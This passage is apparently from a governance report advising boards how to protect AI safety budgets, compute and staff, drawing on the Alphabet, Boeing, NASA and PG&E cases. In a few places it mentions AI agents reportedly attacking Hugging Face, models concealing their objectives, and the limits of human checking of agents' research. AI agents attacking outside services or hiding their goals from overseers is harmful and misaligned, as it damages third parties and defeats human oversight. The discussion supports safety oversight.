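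An AI company could set up a similar trust to pay outside researchers or evaluators. The trustees could rent chips from a cloud provider, but they couldn't buy access to the company's unreleased models, which safety researchers often need most. The company would have to promise that access separately, and managers could restrict it even if the trust remained fully funded.

### Alphabet's settlement with shareholders

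In 2021 two public pension funds sued the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, alleging that they had ignored the risk of Google breaking competition law. The funds sued on Alphabet's behalf, so any settlement would mainly benefit the company. The *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) requires Alphabet to spend at least $500 million on global compliance over up to ten years, create a board committee for risk and compliance, and keep most of the other reforms for at least four years.

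The shareholders' lawyers made the sum sound like a large increase by comparing ten years of future spending with three years of past spending. Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025) calls the sum nearly four times what Alphabet had spent on regulatory readiness in the previous three years.

The judge, Rita Lin, asked what Alphabet had expected to spend without the settlement. Alphabet replied in its *Defendants’ Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that it did not track all its compliance spending centrally and could not answer precisely. Lin said at a July hearing that this answer had set off alarm bells (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025). She compared the pledge to promising her teenage son an allowance of at least $15 when he had been getting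 $20 for ten years.

Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, then said that the programme most like the one in the settlement had cost $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. The $500 million is "nearly four times" the $129 million total, but spread over ten years it is $50 million a year, more than a third less than Alphabet spent on that one programme in 2024. Lin concluded that Alphabet would probably spend far more than $500 million on compliance anyway and that the new committee was the more important gain. Feldman agreed. The shareholders' lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, objected that Alphabet had never presented the $500 million as money it would spend anyway.

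Alphabet fairly argued that the minimum had value because, without a settlement, the company could spend as little as it liked. But a ten-year total protects spending in some years much better than in others. Feldman expected the company to spend the money in much less than ten years, and said it had nearly used up an earlier ten-year commitment of $310 million in five. Spending early may well have been sensible, but if the money runs out after five years, the commitment would not require Alphabet to spend anything in the next five, when a bad year is just as likely. A minimum for each year would prevent this.

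The settlement also protects the money better than it protects the committee. If Alphabet's directors decide in good faith that certain terms no longer serve the company, they can change them. They must take advice from outside lawyers, record their reasons, keep the change narrow, and wait at least 30 days after notifying the shareholders' lawyers. They can change the committee and the compliance reforms this way but not the $500 million, so the part that Lin valued most is easier to change than the money.

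Lin approved the settlement in September 2025 but awarded the shareholders' lawyers $37 million instead of the $80 million they wanted (Eslinger, *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask*, 2025). The court kept the power to enforce the terms (Bloomberg Law, *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms*, 2025). A researcher who relies on a company's public pledge cannot ask a court to enforce it.

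### Boeing's agreements with the Justice Department

In January 2021 US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the aviation regulator about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. They agreed to drop the charge if Boeing met several conditions over three years, including running an effective programme to prevent fraud. This commitment was enforceable because prosecutors could pursue the charge if Boeing broke it. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had failed to run such a programme.

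According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing appointed its first global chief compliance officer in 2020 and took considerable steps to improve its controls, but did not extend its compliance programme far enough into its factories. Boeing's own safety assessments warned that doing assembly work out of sequence could lead it to deliver aircraft that were not airworthy. Prosecutors said that senior executives gave priority to moving aircraft through the factories, and that the compliance department had no part in those assessments. Boeing was paying for a compliance department that did not oversee some of its riskiest work.

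Boeing and prosecutors then negotiated a guilty plea, but a judge rejected it, and in May 2025 they signed a new agreement without one. Boeing agreed to pay a further $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the families of people killed in the two crashes, and to invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety. It must give prosecutors proof of the investment at least every six months. When the agreement ends, Boeing's chief executive and chief compliance officer must certify that the company has met its compliance obligations. Lying in the certificate would be a crime, so both executives have a personal reason to comply. If Boeing sells an important part of its business, the buyer must accept the same obligations, so the commitment can survive a change of owner.

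The $455 million commits Boeing to less new spending than it appears to. The same figure was in the rejected plea deal, and a filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) described it as an average annual increase of about 75 per cent over Boeing's planned compliance spending for 2024. But the $455 million can also go to quality and safety, which the planned figure left out. The investment clause doesn't require Boeing to spend more on quality and safety than it already did. It also counts money from July 2024, ten months before Boeing signed.

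The Justice Department alone decides whether Boeing has broken the agreement, and can extend the two-year term by up to a year or end it early. Boeing chooses its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025). Victims' relatives asked the court to reject the deal. Judge Reed O'Connor wrote that it failed to secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe, but found that he could not block it for that reason. An appeals court refused the families' petitions in 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The families had the most reason to insist on safer aircraft, but they could not enforce the commitment or stop prosecutors from settling for less.

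### How the terms can empty a pledge

A company can keep its pledge and still give safety a very small share of its compute. Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute today and pledges 20 per cent of it to safety, spread over four years. If it uses 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in those years, safety gets 20 of the 4,000 units, or 0.5 per cent. If the firm provides 5 units each year, safety's share falls from 5 per cent in the first year to about 0.2 per cent in the fourth.

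Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute more than tripled in 2025. Under other readings of the same pledge, safety gets much more compute. If the firm provides 20 per cent of today's compute every year, safety gets 80 units, or 2 per cent of the total. If it provides 20 per cent of the compute it uses each year, safety gets 800 units, 40 times the 20 units it gets under the first reading. According to Quartz, one person familiar with OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge said the company had never made clear whether it meant 20 per cent or 5 per cent each year.

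A pledge needs at least six terms to rule out such readings. The examples in the table describe an imaginary company.

| Term | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The total that the percentage applies to | All research compute the company uses in the same quarter |
| Period | When the commitment starts and ends | January 2027 to December 2031 |
| Schedule | How much is due, and when | At least 8 per cent in every quarter |
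| Beneficiary | Who receives the compute and decides how to use it | The alignment research group, whose head chooses the experiments |
| Reporting | Who reports on it, and to whom | The group's head reports any shortfall to the board within 30 days |
| Remedy | What happens if the company falls short | It makes up the shortfall before starting another large training run |

The remedy is the term that companies have most reason to leave out. In the example, if there is a shortfall, the managers who decide where compute goes have to delay their own training run. A promise to "review" the shortfall would only require them to hold a meeting.

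Committing a percentage of research compute to safety work protects that work when a company is growing, but less so when the company shrinks. If research compute falls from 1,000 units a quarter to 700, an 8 per cent share falls from 80 units to 56, which may not be enough to finish the required tests. A fixed amount avoids this problem but becomes a smaller share of compute as the company grows. The board can cover both cases by promising whichever is larger, for instance 8 per cent or 70 units.

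### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the plan needed shareholders' approval. The board could choose to add another 2 per cent of the shares for every 50 per cent rise in Anthropic's value above an undisclosed baseline. The fund could donate to charities, pay particular groups of people directly, and help workers affected by AI.

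The fund is separate from Anthropic's safety budget. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that Anthropic says it keeps safety research within the business because the research also has commercial value. Even if the fund grew very large, Anthropic's own safety researchers might not get any more chips.

Anthropic's fund also differs from Meta's trust in who controls the assets. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. A sole owner can normally rewrite such a company's rules or close it, unless it has given someone else the power to object. If Anthropic became insolvent, its creditors could ordinarily claim its ownership of the fund. The fund would also be worth least when Anthropic was doing badly, because it would hold Anthropic's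 shares. Anthropic promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the following months. It could make the fund much harder to undo by giving outsiders a veto over changes to its purpose. Until it does, a director should treat the fund as a serious statement of intent that the company can still revise.

### Weakened promises to pause

Several AI companies have promised to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not make it safe enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose grades came from an independent panel of seven experts, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer complained of a "moving goalpost".

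Some of the companies gave competition as a reason. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Google DeepMind has argued that one company's security measures are worth much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

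This argument has some merit, because a company that stops alone may give up its position and delay dangerous models only briefly. But the companies already had rivals when they made the pledges. As the race became closer, each company had more to lose by pausing, and it could still withdraw its pledge easily because it could rewrite its own policy without outside approval.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause that other leading developers would join. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company has committed to move first, and the proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. In Williamson's terms, each company would have to post a hostage that it would lose if it kept developing during a pause, and all of them would have to accept the same judge.

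Competition is a weaker reason for cutting safety research than for refusing to pause development. A company that keeps 5 per cent of its compute for safety can still develop and sell models with the rest. If managers cite rivals to justify a cut, the board can ask how many days of delay it would avoid.

### What the law requires on resources

The European Union comes closest to regulating safety resources directly. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. They can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for these risks. Those resources include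 staff, money, access to information and compute. A board that had never seen the safety team's compute budget would struggle to show that it had overseen their allocation.

The Code doesn't specify how much is appropriate. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

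A company would find it very hard to repeal a statute such as California's SB 53, but it may pay little for breaking it. The law sets no minimum for safety staff, money or compute. If a developer breaks its own safety framework, only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is less than an hour's sales for a company with revenue of $10 billion a year.

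SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the board writes a minimum level of safety compute into the framework, the attorney general has grounds to act when managers ignore that minimum, and managers who want to lower it must publish their reasons. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep firm numbers out of frameworks, so the board will probably have to ask for one.

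### When a company should be able to change its mind

A commitment that nobody can change may fund obsolete work. A company that promised in 2022 to spend a fixed sum for ten years on people reading a model's answers one by one would now be funding a method that can't keep up with thousands of AI agents. Feldman told Lin that Alphabet had deliberately left its board free to decide how to spend the $500 million. He said new European laws had recently required resources that few people had expected, and that within two years most of the money might go to AI regulation in Europe.

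Minimums can also lead managers to treat the minimum as the right amount and stop there, or to waste money at the end of the year to reach it. In a severe crisis, a company that can't cut anything may fail, ending its safety programme too. In Williamson's model, the hostage makes the customer count the supplier's loss before cancelling, but sometimes the customer should still cancel.

These are good reasons to leave the choice of projects open, but weaker reasons to leave the total funding open. A board can fix the amount and the recipient for five years and still let the safety staff change their research every month. If a test becomes obsolete, they can spend the money on a better one.

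Alphabet's procedure for changing its reforms is a reasonable model for cuts to the total. It requires written reasons, outside advice and 30 days' notice. An AI company would have no shareholders' lawyers to notify, so it would have to decide who receives the notice. The head of safety and an outside evaluator are sensible choices if both can reply to the full board before the change takes effect. The board could also rule that safety research may not fall by a larger percentage than capability research in the same year. Managers could still cut both in an emergency, but they could no longer take compute from safety to speed up the next model.

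## What do staffing and turnover reveal?

A protected budget does little for a safety programme if the people who knew how to use it have left. Managers can also weaken a programme without cutting its budget, by leaving posts empty or replacing experienced researchers with beginners. The personnel department already holds most of the records a board would need to see this happening.

### Staffing facts that bear on permanence

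A company that wants to shrink a team of permanent employees has to dismiss people, move them or wait for them to leave. If the team is made up of research fellows on six-month contracts, or engineers on loan from a product team, the company only has to let those arrangements end. Fellowships are a good way to find new researchers, but a programme that relies on fellows to run essential tests could lose those tests within months. A board should see permanent and temporary posts listed separately.

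Vacancies are even easier to cut. Suppose a safety programme has 50 posts, and 12 have been empty since the spring. A hiring freeze would turn those vacancies into a lasting cut that nobody had proposed. The posts may be empty only because good safety researchers are scarce. The board can compare how long the company takes to fill equally specialised product research posts, and ask whether managers have raised the salary on offer, as they probably would for a post they badly wanted to fill.

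Length of service matters because experienced researchers remember why the company adopted a test and know whom to ask when a result looks odd. Seniority matters when someone has to object to a launch, since a junior evaluator will probably give way to a vice-president with a deadline. Pay and promotion affect whether able people stay long enough to become senior. If product researchers are typically promoted after two years and safety researchers after three, ambitious people will move to the product teams, and the record of internal transfers will show it. If bonuses are tied to launches, a safety researcher who delays a launch loses money.

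The head of safety also needs a successor ready to take over. Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI, left in November 2024. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that a later head, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 and that Saachi Jain took over, at first on an interim basis. An interim head will find it hard to refuse a launch or fight for next year's budget if the executives they must oppose will decide whether to make the appointment permanent. A board can ask for a named deputy who has already run a release review alone.

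Directors can learn little from personnel records about whether safety staff can delay a release. OpenAI says it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) describes that as an early decision of Anthropic Labs, a unit that develops experimental products. A better test of the safety staff's authority is a case in which they wanted to wait and the product leaders did not. Directors can ask for the most recent such case and find out how the career of the person who insisted on waiting has gone since.

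### How a steady headcount can hide decline

A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, including 40 safety staff who have each worked there for at least two years. During the year, half of the safety staff leave and managers replace them with new hires. In the first year, a new hire does perhaps half as much work as an experienced colleague, and training the new hires takes up a fifth of the experienced staff's time. The 20 who stayed therefore do the work of 16 experienced people, and the 20 new hires do the work of 10. Meanwhile, the rest of the company triples in size.

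| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 40 | 40 |
| Safety staff with at least two years' service | 40 | 20 |
| Work the team can do, in experienced full-time staff | 40 | 26 |
| All other employees | 960 | 2,880 |
| Other employees for each unit of safety work | 24 | 111 |

The team can do about a third less work than before, and that work has to cover three times as many colleagues. A director who saw only the first row would miss both changes. If nobody else leaves, the team should recover most of its capacity within a year or two as the newcomers learn, but it will still be far too small for the company. The number of other employees is a crude measure of how much there is to check, because ten people training models make more work for safety staff than a hundred salespeople. A board might prefer to count releases or large training runs.

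AI companies do grow this fast. Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, according to The Information, and had about 2,300 at the end of 2025, Observer reports. By November 2026 it had more than 5,000, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), so more than half of its employees must have joined that year. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

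OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 during 2026, with most of the new posts in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* (2026). Some of the researchers may work on safety. Even three or four years is long service at companies like OpenAI. David Robinson, who resigned from its safety staff in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years, described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

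### How many people work on safety?

The main AI companies do not publish how many people work on safety. Early in 2026 a Bloomberg columnist asked four of them, got no figures, and turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm. As Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* recounts, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 per cent of the more than 11,000 people employed there.

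Glass.ai's estimate could be too high, because it included fellows on temporary contracts and people who report flaws for rewards (bug bounties), or too low, because it will have missed employees who say little about their work online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, and again declined to supply their own. Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams. The figures are probably good enough to show that the four companies had hundreds of full-time safety staff and not many thousands, but they are too rough to rank the companies or detect a cut in staff.

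Outside estimates are also out of date. If Anthropic did have 119 safety staff when it employed about 2,300 people, they made up 5 per cent of the company, and it would need about 260 to keep that share now. Its directors can get the true number within a day. If it is several times the outside estimate, they should ask for the names and ask what a few of those people did last week.

A few people can still do important work. According to Mint, one person was the main author of the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. In a headcount, that person would count the same as a new hire, although the company would lose far more if they left.

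### Who has left, and what they said

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, said that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people) remained by that August. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, names the two leaders of the Superalignment team and eight others who left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo did not think they had acted together, and described "people sort of individually giving up". He suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it, but he could not speak for all of them. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record.

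Robinson complained in 2026 mainly about OpenAI's culture and pace. He had helped draft the company's framework for catastrophic risks and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to NDTV Profit. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage.

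According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, Robinson said he could have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had very little time for anything larger. A board can look for the same problem by asking what share of the safety staff's hours last quarter went on the next launch. If nearly all of them did, the programme has little time to study dangers that aren't tied to a launch date.

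Anthropic has lost people for similar reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September over safety concerns.

People who publish their reasons for leaving are not typical of everyone who leaves. Some critics claim the public resignations are part of a coordinated campaign, which those accused deny. Robinson hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was entirely his own. A board can avoid depending on the public cases by having someone outside management interview everyone who leaves the safety programme, once when they leave and again six months later, when they may speak more freely.

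### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. METR had examined OpenAI's records of the attack.

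Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, she said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get IT to remove her access afterwards.

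OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement to the US broadcaster NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, it said they had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had published. It gave no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

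Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both may be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. OpenAI's directors can find out much more. They can ask a lawyer independent of management to read the files, compare when the investigation began with when the researchers gave their warnings, and check what happened to product staff who had mishandled information in similar ways. OpenAI's account becomes much more convincing if those employees also lost their jobs, and less convincing if they got a reminder about the policy.

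The three researchers also said that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if every accusation against them is accurate, because colleagues who don't know why they were dismissed have to guess. The directors could check whether safety staff raised fewer concerns, or contacted outside evaluators less often, in the months after the dismissals.

### Meta and Virtue AI

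A company can gain and lose safety staff within months. Meta hired the founders and employees of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests and protects AI systems, in June 2026 and parted with them about four months later. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". The spokesperson blamed clashing work styles and said that Meta's AI laboratory remained focused on safety.

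That explanation may well be true, since teams hired as a group often fit badly into a large company. Meta used the same method earlier in the year to hire the people behind Dreamer, a start-up for building AI agents, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. If most of the product teams hired this way are still at Meta after a year, its directors should ask why the safety team was different. They should also ask who now does the work the safety team was hired to do. Any board can avoid counting such hires too early by asking how many of the safety staff hired last year are still in their posts.

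### Why safety staff leave

Safety researchers may leave because a rival offers them more money, because they disagree with the company, because people in the industry change jobs often, or because they broke a rule. The most useful comparison is with product researchers of similar seniority, whom rivals are equally keen to hire. If a fifth of each group leaves every year, the safety programme has no special retention problem, though it may still be losing people faster than it can train replacements.

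Turnover rates for small teams need careful interpretation, because a few resignations can double them. Suppose a quarter of OpenAI's other researchers left each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose seven or eight people in an average year. The AGI safety group reportedly lost 14 or more in 2024. If each person decided independently whether to leave, a loss that large would happen less than once in a hundred years. Colleagues do influence each other, and the resignation of two leaders probably prompted others, so such a loss is less rare than that. Ordinary turnover is still unlikely to explain all of it.

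OpenAI has lost senior people from many departments. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists ten other prominent departures in 2026, among them the chief operating officer, the chief revenue officer and the chief marketing officer. Three of the ten had jobs connected with safety: the head of ethics, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, the "chief futurist" who had led the Mission Alignment team until February. That is a large share for a small part of the workforce, but the list includes only well-known people, so it can't be used to work out a turnover rate.

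Where departing employees go and what they give up can help a board tell whether they left for a better offer or over a disagreement. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. A better salary elsewhere would not explain that refusal. OpenAI later released former employees from such promises. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, which could reflect a better offer, a disagreement or both.

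OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has attributed the departures of safety researchers to a difference of outlook. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, he told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. If he is right, higher pay would not have kept many of these researchers. Turnover would eventually fall once the company had replaced them with people who share his views, so low turnover can mean that those most likely to object have already left.

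The people who left may also be wrong about the danger. Goldman notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun think the fear of AI destroying humanity is overblown. But a board can't easily dismiss its departing safety staff for that reason if it has approved a statement warning investors of catastrophe.

### When agents do the research

Headcount will become an even weaker indicator as AI agents take over more of the research. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centres on AI that improves AI. A board therefore needs to know how much compute the safety programme's agents use and how much the agents doing capability research use. Managers can cut the safety agents' compute overnight without dismissing anyone.

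The board also needs to know how much time people have to check the agents' work. Suppose 20 safety researchers can each spend ten hours a week on checking, and each experiment takes an hour to check. If agents complete 400 experiments a week, the researchers can check half of them. If managers then triple the agents' compute and the agents complete 1,200, the researchers can check only a sixth, even though headcount has stayed the same.

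It may be acceptable for people not to check every result from AI agents if they check a random sample and other models screen the rest. But Anthropic has warned that models may conceal their objectives, so it would be unwise to let one model be the only judge of another's safety research. A quarterly report could give the hours available for checking, the share of agents' results that a person examined, and the number of serious errors found in a random sample.

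With AI agents, fewer people may be enough to do the research, but a company also needs employees who can object. A director can question a researcher in private, and a researcher can resign or refuse to sign a safety report. Managers, however, decide what the agents work on and can quickly switch them off.

### Protecting staff who raise concerns

Researchers will object more readily if the law protects their jobs. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

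This protection has gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not cover a contractor or a product engineer who happens to notice a problem. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR. A researcher who works with an outside evaluator depends largely on the company's own rules, so the board should make sure those rules say in writing what staff may share.

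Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, which could include a false statement to investors about safety tests. It would probably not protect someone who merely thought a lawful test was too weak. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to let these employees report anonymously, to send monthly updates to those who do, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. A director who has never seen any of these reports should ask why.

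Staff need a way to reach directors before a dispute becomes serious. Balesni, Korbak and Wang addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, according to The Indian Express, but they had already lost their jobs. Audit committees commonly meet a company's internal auditors without executives present, and a board could hold similar meetings each quarter with several safety researchers, choosing different people each time. If these meetings were routine, nobody would have to single themselves out by asking for one.

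One director can test the reporting channel by having a trusted employee send a realistic concern through it, then checking how long it takes to reach the board and whether anyone softened it on the way. An outside firm can ask staff anonymously whether they know how to contact a director and whether they think doing so would harm their careers. A low number of reports is not reassuring if many employees expect to suffer for making one.

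The board should also track what happens to people who raised concerns under their own names. A year later, someone independent of management can check whether they still work at the company and compare their pay and promotions with those of similar colleagues. There may be few cases, and some people will have left for unrelated reasons, so a director should speak to everyone who raised a concern.

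## Should safety have its own budget, and who can protect it?

A reporting line is the chain of people who set a team's budget, judge its work and can overrule it. If the executive who launches a product also controls the safety staff's budget and promotions, the staff have to consider their own prospects before objecting to the launch. A company can avoid this by giving safety staff a separate budget and reporting line, but then they may hear about the product too late to change it. NASA has the longest public record of trying to separate safety staff from the programmes they check.

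### NASA after Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. A presidential commission led by William Rogers traced the accident to a seal in a booster rocket. It also criticised NASA's "silent safety program". NASA had cut its safety staff, and two of its centres had put their safety offices under the managers whose work those offices were meant to check. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety and had a staff of about 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued in a conference call that it was too cold to fly. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

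The commission told NASA to set up a safety office independent of its programmes, under an official who reported to the head of the agency. NASA created the office that year, but the centres and the shuttle programme still funded the safety staff at the centres. In 1990 Congress's auditors recommended in *Space Program Safety* that NASA fund its safety organisations centrally. NASA had still not done so when Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven astronauts.

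A piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, and managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had attended the important meetings but hardly spoken. They could not afford to do their own detailed analysis, so they had to accept the programme's conclusions or argue with people who had far more information. The investigation board also concluded that NASA had never given the safety office the direct authority that the Rogers commission intended.

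The Columbia board called for independence in money and decisions. It wanted headquarters to fund a technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could grant waivers, which let a shuttle fly without meeting a requirement, or decide what counted as an anomaly. The power to define anomalies mattered because the shuttle was never supposed to shed foam, but managers had seen it happen so often that they treated it as a maintenance problem. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff.

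NASA set up its Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. Headquarters pays for the center, which borrows specialists from across the agency to run its own tests and analyses. NASA also appointed independent technical authorities, then replaced the first version of that system in 2006 with one that runs partly through the directors of its centres. Engineering, safety and medical officials can now take a disagreement up to the head of the agency, and NASA's rules require it to fund their authority separately from the programmes they oversee.

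The new arrangement soon produced an open disagreement. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had dealt with another possible source of foam. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely. Griffin had to make the decision himself and explain it in public, whereas in 1986 the most senior officials had not known about the engineers' objections.

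The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weaker evidence of success than it seems. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, it would have had about a two-thirds chance of completing 22 flights safely if nothing had improved. Some problems have also persisted. In 2024 NASA sent two astronauts to the space station in Boeing's Starliner capsule. The capsule's thrusters malfunctioned, and NASA brought it home without the astronauts. NASA's report on the flight, published in February 2026, criticised leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware. Separate funding gives safety officials the means to disagree, but it only helps if the people in charge listen to them.

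### How Pacific Gas and Electric's unspent money became profit

Ring-fencing means setting aside money or compute so that it cannot be moved to another purpose without special approval. The case of a California gas company shows why a budget alone does not prevent such moves.

In September 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. PG&E is a regulated monopoly. Every few years the California Public Utilities Commission examines its forecast costs and lets it charge customers enough to cover them and earn a reasonable profit. Traditionally, a company that spent less than the forecast kept the difference until the next review, which rewarded it for postponing inspections as well as for becoming more efficient.

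After the explosion, the commission hired Overland Consulting to compare PG&E's spending on gas transmission with what it had been allowed to collect. Overland's audit found that over more than a decade the company spent roughly $40 million less than authorised on operations and maintenance, and over $90 million less on capital projects. From 1999 to 2010 the gas transmission business also took in about $430 million more than it needed to earn its authorised profit, so PG&E had enough money to spend the full amount on its pipelines. PG&E disputed the auditors' method in the later penalty case. The underspending was a small percentage of the total, and nobody can show that spending the money would have prevented the explosion.

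The company had also switched some inspections from devices that travel through the pipe to a cheaper method that mainly detects corrosion. That method could not have found the kind of bad weld that failed at San Bruno. A manager comparing the numbers of planned and completed inspections would not have noticed the change.

In 2011 California passed a law requiring gas companies to use a balancing account for their programmes to find and repair weak transmission pipelines. The company records what it collects for this work and what it spends, and returns any unspent money to customers, with interest, at the end of each rate period. Suppose the regulator authorises $100 million. If the company spends $80 million, it returns $20 million to customers, so it gains nothing by underspending. If it spends $110 million, its shareholders pay the extra $10 million under a one-way account, while a two-way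 account would let it recover some or all of that from customers.

A one-way account removes the reward for cutting safety work, but it doesn't ensure that the work gets done. It also gives the company a reason to stop spending at the authorised amount, even when inspectors find more problems than expected. And it protects only the work it covers. In 2018 one of PG&E's old electricity lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people.

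An AI company has no regulator to set its safety budget and no captive customers to refund, but its board can apply the same principle. Unspent safety money could go into a reserve that managers cannot use for anything else, and the company could exclude it from the profit figure used to set their bonuses. Compute needs a different rule because unused chip time cannot be saved. As with a compute pledge, the board could require managers to make up any shortfall before starting the next large training run. The head of safety should be able to decline the extra hours, because researchers might otherwise run pointless experiments to use them up.

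### What separation can cost

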